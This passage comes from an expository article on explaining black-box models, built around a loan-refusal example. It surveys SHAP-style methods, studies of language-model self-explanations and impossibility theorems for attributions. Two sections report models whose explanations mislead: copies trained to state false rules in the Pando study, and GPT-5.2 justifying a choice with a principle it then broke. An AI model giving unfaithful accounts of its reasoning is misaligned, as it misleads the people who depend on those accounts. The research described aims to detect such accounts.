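$$\phi(f) = \phi(g) + \phi(f-g)$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $g$ is the set of trees and $\phi$ is the interaction value of one group. ProxySHAP computes the trees' contribution to $\phi$ exactly, then uses the same queries to estimate the rest. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by a large factor. This error is the distance from the true interaction values, so it doesn't measure how well a short explanation predicts the model's outputs.

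The correction can add more noise than it removes, especially for groups of three or more. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. The applicant has 100 sentences, so the bank would usually have to omit the correction and rely on the trees alone.

| Method | Simple model | Queries for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | sparse weighted sum | 32 to 256 |
| gSMILE | weighted sum | 30 or 60 in the tests above |
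| SPEX | sparse sum over groups | about 20,000 for 100 features |
| ProxySPEX | boosted trees, then a sum over groups | about a tenth of SPEX's number |
| ProxySHAP | boosted trees with optional correction | 2,048 in an image-and-caption example |

The counts aren't equally expensive. ContextCite's queries score existing text, while each gSMILE query needs a complete new answer or picture.

### Asking the model to explain itself

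The bank could avoid all these queries by asking the language model for its reasons, but the reply is another output of the same model and may be false. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next.

They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions about, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or a person earns over $50,000. Each of 18 language models answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a related question that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. There were 7,000 such pairs of questions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

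$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it adds 9 of the 30 percentage points available, so the score is 30%.

Every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it broke that principle and swerved, killing the men again.

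In the income questions, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. The failures therefore did not look mainly like attempts to hide bias. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models have difficulty describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

They also replaced each explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful, even when the other model was stronger. They conclude that self-explanations contain knowledge that external methods cannot replicate. The comparison supports a narrower claim, because the other model had only given the same answer and wasn't fitted to hundreds of the black box's outputs, as a surrogate would be. If the questions had ten features with three possible values each, only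 200 others would differ in one or two features. The bank could learn all of those answers by querying the model 200 times, so the advantage of a self-explanation is that it takes one query.

Better prediction is also closer to fidelity than to faithfulness, because an explanation could improve prediction and still make the same mistake as the account-age surrogate. Changing only one or two features at a time makes that mistake less likely.

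### Models with planted rules

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used models trained to follow known rules, whereas nobody knew the models' real rules in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions with random decision trees, each using one to four of ten fields. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some had no training in explanation, and some learned to give a false rule based on entirely different fields.

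An automated investigator saw a copy's answers to ten random inputs and had to predict its answers to 90 others. It could also receive either the copy's own explanation or the output of one tool that examines the network's internals. When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were absent or false, tools based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each field, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several of the more complex tools did not reliably help.

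Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what internal access can add:

$$\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $D$ is the set of queries and answers, $V$ is the model's explanation, $W$ is the tool's output, and $\mathrm{Acc}^{*}$ is the best accuracy achievable with the information listed. $I$ measures how much the tool reveals about the answer $Y$ to a new input $X$ beyond what the investigator already knows. If the queries already determine every answer, $I$ is zero and looking inside the network can't improve the predictions.

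*Pando* therefore shows that internal tools can find information that ten random queries miss, but it doesn't show that query-only explainers must do badly. The ranking of the methods stayed the same with 3 to 50 random queries, whereas SPEX uses thousands of deliberately chosen ones. Even a few chosen queries can expose a false explanation. If a copy's explanation cites a field that its rule ignores, changing only that field should almost never change the answer, while random inputs change many fields at once.

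The bank can combine the two approaches by using the model's explanation to decide what to test. Suppose the explanation cites five sentences in the applicant's file as reasons. An explainer could give each sentence a switch and use a sixth switch to remove the other 95 sentences together. Measuring every interaction among the six switches would take only 64 queries. If the sixth switch changes the log-odds of refusal, the model relied on something the explanation left out, and the bank can search the remaining sentences with ContextCite or ProxySPEX. If it changes nothing, the five sentences are probably enough, although effects among the other 95 could cancel out.

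## What a faithful local explanation can still fail to reveal

Suppose the bank fixes every fault covered so far. Its features translate exactly, it can make unlimited queries, and the explanation it sends correctly describes the model. The applicant may still learn very little, because a correct statement about one decision can be true of many models that would treat other people, or her own next application, very differently.

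### Counting the models that remain possible

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, treat an explanation as a clue about the model. Before reading it, the applicant knows her own result and perhaps the kind of model the bank uses. Many models fit those facts, and the explanation is informative if it rules out enough of them.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models she considers possible. One subset contains the models that give her the same output as the real one. A smaller subset contains those that also give her the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the smaller subset has a lower Rademacher complexity, which for any set of models $\mathcal{G}$ is

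$$R_n(\mathcal{G}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. We draw $n$ random applicants $x_i$ and toss a coin for each to get a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1. We then find the model $g$ in the set, with outputs between −1 and 1, that has the highest average of $\sigma_i g(x_i)$ over the applicants. The complexity is the mean of this highest score over many repetitions. A set with only one model scores 0, because it matches the labels only by chance, and a set that can match every pattern of labels scores 1. For two applicants, a set containing just "refuse everyone" and "approve everyone" scores 1/2, because the best score is 1 when the labels are the same, which happens half the time, and 0 when they differ.

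The definition excludes some explanations that are faithful but useless. The reply "the model gave you a risk of 70%" is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't rule out any models she hadn't already ruled out. The definition also excludes explanations that rule out only a few odd models. For a decision tree, the gradient at her data is zero unless a cut-off equals one of her values. Learning that the gradient is zero rules out the trees with such a cut-off, but the remaining trees can fit coin tosses as well as the full set could.

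How much a loan applicant can learn from an explanation depends on what she already knows about the model. Suppose she owes 50% of her income, and the bank correctly tells her that the model would approve her if she owed 39%. If she knows that the model only checks whether debt is above some limit, she can conclude that the limit lies between 39% and 50% and that the model approves everyone who owes less than 39%. If, for all she knows, the model could be a decision tree of any depth, it might approve people who owe 39% and refuse people who owe 38.9%.

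### Correct explanations of complex models

Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for several common explanations, assuming that a program computes each one without error:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model could be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | any function with limited slopes that change slowly |
| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | a tree up to a fixed depth |
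| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth or any differentiable function | a tree up to a fixed depth |
| The closest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth or any differentiable function |

The proof for gradients starts with a smooth model that gives the applicant the right output and fits the coin tosses of $n$ random people as well as possible. Its slope at her data may be wrong. But if the features are continuous, none of those people has exactly her data, so some small region around her data contains none of them. Bending the model only within that region corrects the slope without changing the output for anyone in the sample. The models that share her explanation can therefore fit every pattern that the larger set can fit.

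The bend can be tiny. Let $d$ be debt as a percentage of income, and add $0.01\sin(1000(d-50))$ to the model's risk in percentage points. This changes the risk by at most 0.01 points, but it increases the slope at a debt of 50% by 10 points of risk per point of debt. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative even if she knows that the model stays within a small fixed distance of some straight line. Limiting the model's steepness doesn't help by itself. The slope must also change slowly enough for its value at one point to constrain the values nearby.

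The applicant's SHAP values can fail to reveal how the model treats other people, even though SHAP looks safer because it uses the model's outputs for people far from her. Günther and colleagues study the version that KernelSHAP estimates, which replaces switched-off features with values from other people. In this version, her SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with her. With continuous features, a random person shares none. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled person in a separate tiny leaf with any label and still produce the right SHAP values for her. The same result holds for models without interactions if each feature's curve is a deep tree, although SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to such a model exactly.

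### How much "uninformative" rules out

These theorems are weaker than the word "uninformative" suggests. They concern whether the remaining models could fit any labels on a finite sample, not whether the next decision is predictable. If an anchor has a precision of 95%, the model refuses 95% of the people who satisfy the rule, so predicting a refusal for a random one of them will be right 95% of the time, however complicated the model is. The anchor still counts as uninformative for deep trees, because such a tree could place every sampled person among the other 5%. A surrogate's measured fidelity is useful for the same reason. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 97% of simulated applicants will correctly predict the model's decision for 97% of new applicants drawn in the same way.

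The definition also gives no weight to any single point, though one point may be all the applicant cares about. If she reduces her debt to exactly 39% and nothing else about her changes, the same model will approve her. The letter gave her a correct target, although it revealed nothing about other applicants.

The proofs for SHAP and counterfactuals also assume continuous features. Missed payments are counted in whole numbers, so thousands of customers share the applicant's value of two. The argument about SHAP therefore doesn't apply to such a table without modification.

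The favourable results also guarantee little in practice. Suppose the bank's model adds up 300 trees of depth 6. Stacking them would give a single tree of depth at most 1,800, so by the theorem the model's SHAP values are informative for a large enough sample. But the proof uses at least $2^{1800}$ sampled people, a number with over 540 digits. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation carries. They also point out that image classifiers can be accurate with low curvature, so even a set of smooth models can be quite complex.

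Even with these qualifications, a gradient, a list of SHAP values or a single counterfactual comes with no guarantee of where else it holds, and for a complex model nobody can work that out from the explanation alone. This is true even if the bank is honest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such explanations fail when their providers and recipients have opposing interests.

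### Explanations that hold for a whole region

The exceptions in the table suggest a remedy, which is to use explanations that cover a region of cases. An anchor without exceptions fixes the decision for everyone who satisfies its rule. The closest possible counterfactual also covers a region, because everyone nearer to the applicant than the counterfactual must get the applicant's decision. Most software searches only for some nearby case with a different decision, so its counterfactuals don't guarantee this. For gradients, Günther and colleagues propose adding a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. This makes gradients informative about any differentiable model of limited steepness.

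A modular explainer could include a component that checks such a region. The bank can do this for its own trees. For each tree, a program finds the leaves that someone satisfying a proposed rule could reach, and takes the smallest contribution to the risk score among them. Nobody covered by the rule can score below the sum of these minimums, so if the sum is above the threshold for refusal, the rule has no exceptions. The method never confirms a false rule, but it may fail to confirm one with no exceptions, because the minimums in different trees may belong to different people.

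An outsider with only query access can't rule out exceptions in this way. If 1% of the people covered were exceptions, 300 random queries would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Finding none in 300 queries is therefore good evidence that exceptions are rarer than 1%, but no finite number of queries to an arbitrary model over continuous features can show that there are none. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study auditors or groups of users who pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check them for consistency, and prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes.

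Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations are suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses unless a developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. They believe this applies under the EU's AI Act, which is their judgement about what the Act's purposes demand. The theorems can't determine what counts as an adequate explanation under a law, and a lawmaker might accept one that doesn't show how the model treats other people.

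### Attributions that have to add up

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask the more practical question of whether someone can use an attribution to tell what would happen if one feature changed.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output for the explained input and its average output over the baseline, a set of reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

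A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Completeness then fixes the attribution, which must equal the output minus the average. Suppose the applicant owes 50% of her income, and half of the reference applicants owe 10% and the other half 90%. Two models could give these risks:

| | Debt 10% | Debt 45% | Debt 50% | Debt 90% | Attribution to debt at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 50% | 60% | 60% | +20 |
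| Model B | 20% | 70% | 60% | 60% | +20 |

Both attributions are correct, because her risk is 60% and the average over the baseline is 40%. Yet paying off some of her debt would lower her risk by 10 points under Model A and raise it by 10 points under Model B. A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that reducing the feature would reduce the output. An attribution of zero doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant either. Debt would get zero in any one-feature model that gave her exactly the average risk, however steeply the risk changed near her level of debt.

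The general theorem concerns any rule for choosing between two hypotheses, such as "more debt raises her risk" and "more debt lowers it", by looking only at the attributions. The rule's specificity is the chance that it keeps the first hypothesis when that is true, and its sensitivity is the chance that it rejects the first when the second is true. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. Then

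$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 1/2 for each, so no rule can beat guessing. The proof constructs two models that behave in the two ways near the applicant but have the same attribution, as in the table. It requires the possible models to include simple piecewise linear functions, which moderately large neural networks can represent, and some of the baseline to lie outside the range of changes she is considering.

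For any differentiable model, the plain gradient gives the correct answer for sufficiently small changes. This doesn't contradict Günther and colleagues' result, because without a limit on how fast the gradient can vary, nobody knows how small those changes have to be.

### From the worst case to trained networks

A theorem about the worst model might not matter if training rarely produces such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. In a family of one-feature models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differed from the sign of the model's slope for between 25% and 50% of the models.

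They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, and explained 20 cases per network. One task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature, by up to 10% of its range, would increase the output more. The other was to decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

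This is good evidence that the problem occurs in ordinary networks. The experiment used Shapley values to answer a question they aren't designed for, so it doesn't show that SHAP computes the wrong numbers. But people do use Shapley values this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who concluded in a study of clinical trials that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

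The image results are weaker evidence about explainers in normal use, because each feature was a single pixel instead of a segment. LIME also ran without switches and sampled close to each case, which suited a test of small changes. The tests didn't include tree ensembles like the bank's model, but Models A and B could just as well be trees.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model to answer it. An applicant who wants to know whether reducing her debt would help needs the model's output at a few lower debt levels, not an attribution for all forty features.

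The number of queries needed depends on how fast the output can change. Suppose the risk can't move by more than 1 point per point of debt, and the bank wants to know whether it moves at least 1 point from its starting value anywhere in the next 5 points of debt. Five evenly spaced queries are enough, because if the risk moves that much somewhere, it will still be at least half a point from its starting value at the nearest query. Testing several features at once takes many more queries, because the features could matter only in combination. For ten features with similar limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 queries to detect an effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms.

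Decision trees have no such limit on their rate of change, since their outputs jump at each cut-off, but the bank can read the cut-offs from its own model. If its trees contain 60 different cut-offs for debt between 30% and 50% of income, one query in each of the 61 intervals they create gives the exact effect of moving her debt to any level in that range except the cut-offs themselves, with everything else held fixed. A modular explainer could use a surrogate only to choose the two or three most important features, then run this check on each and print the results in the letter.

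The answers would still be limited to those questions, so sixty-one queries about debt wouldn't reveal what would happen if her income also fell.

### No explanation suits every neighbourhood

Attributions fail Bilodeau and colleagues' test partly because the baseline can be far from the change the user cares about. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that a similar mismatch affects a wide range of methods. They prove that eight of them, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, can be written as fitting a linear model near the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

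Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. For a given kind of simple model, the largest error over all inputs has a smallest possible value, $d$. Any explanation that uses that kind of model must therefore be wrong by at least $d$ on some input. So however well the explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood, around that input, where its largest error is at least $d$.

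In the earlier model with one feature, risk climbs steeply between debts of 40% and 50%. The line with the smallest maximum error for debts from 0% to 100% is $-6 + 0.8d$, where $d$ now stands for debt, and it is off by as much as 16 points. The line that fits perfectly for people who owe more than 50% is off by 35 points for someone who owes 40%.

The theorem matters little once the user has chosen a neighbourhood, because other neighbourhoods are then irrelevant. It also doesn't matter when the black box is itself a weighted sum, because $d$ is then zero. In practice, the theorem means that an explainer, like a fidelity score, can be judged only on stated inputs.

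Han and colleagues turn this special case into a test for choosing between methods. If the black box is the same kind of simple model as the surrogate, the method should return that model exactly for at least one neighbourhood. Ordinary LIME with bins can't pass this test, since it distorted the coefficients of a weighted sum in Garreau and von Luxburg's experiment. An engineer can run the test on any new combination of components before trusting it with a complicated model. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method that recovers every weighted sum may still describe a network badly.

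### Correlated features and retrained models

When two features usually vary together, training can produce a model that relies on either one with almost the same accuracy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use this to argue that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is stable if retraining the model with a different random seed doesn't change it. It is "complete" here if it puts every pair of features in order, not if attributions add up.

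The core of the proof is a case in which two features, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio, are strongly correlated. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces an equally accurate model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for the first model and the ratio first for the second, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can meet both requirements only by treating the two features as tied, which makes it incomplete.

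As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which averages SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models and reports ties where the models disagree. They say that DASH reduces the rate of ranking reversals to below 1%, and that 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed had unstable rankings.

*The Attribution Impossibility* is a manuscript by three independent researchers and doesn't report any peer review. The researchers checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This guards against faulty logic but can't show that the assumptions describe real models. For example, the more detailed results assume that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model uses it. The manuscript also misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both.

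Even if every theorem is right, the core result limits claims about models in general more than explanations of one model. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender whose stated reason for a refusal changes from one training run to the next, and they call the reason a coin flip. But the applicant asked about the model that refused her. If that model relied on income and a retrained one would rely on the debt-to-income ratio, a faithful explainer should give a different reason for each. An average over 25 models would include 24 that had no part in her refusal.

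The result matters more for a bank that wants to tell its supervisor which features predict default, or that claims its model avoids a feature correlated with race or sex. The supervisor should ask for results from several training runs, because the next routine update may reverse the ranking of features. Caraker and colleagues argue that the AI Act already requires providers to warn of this, since it obliges them to disclose known and foreseeable circumstances that may create risks.

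Correlation also affects the quality of explanations for a single model. In a short conference abstract, Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) report testing five explainers on artificial problems with known answers and finding that correlation between features affected the results more than the choice of method did. This finding agrees with the account-age example. An explainer could list correlated features as a group.

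### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model in order to learn about what it predicts, as in the diabetes study described earlier. Oh defended that practice in 2024. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation of it are not enough to justify a claim about how the world works.

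Researchers establish a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the causes or mechanisms behind the outcomes. For example, a quartz clock reliably predicts when the sun will be highest, but even a complete and accurate account of how the clock works would describe a vibrating crystal without revealing that the earth turns.

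Oh and Jin distinguish between concluding that the phenomenon does work through the feature the model uses and concluding only that it possibly does, which makes the feature a hypothesis worth testing. The model and its explanation can't establish the first conclusion by themselves. Oh and Jin think even the second needs outside support, such as existing theory, evidence from a similar system that scientists already understand, or a way to test the idea. Otherwise the feature could be a quirk of the training data, like the word "Posting" in the classifier of newsgroup posts.

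Oh and Jin make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often scientists go wrong. They say that careful researchers already look for independent evidence before publishing a claim about mechanism. The requirement for a hypothesis is easy to meet when scientists can measure the feature directly, so the argument restricts what they may claim more than which methods they may use. A model that correctly predicted experimental results would provide better evidence about causes than one tested only on observations, but Oh and Jin count interventions as evidence from outside the model and its explanation.

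In the diabetes study, even a perfect explanation of the network would not have shown whether the fat cells near the islets contribute to diabetes, result from it or share a cause with it. To find out, researchers would have to change the amount of fat around the islets, for instance in animals, and see whether diabetes becomes more or less common.
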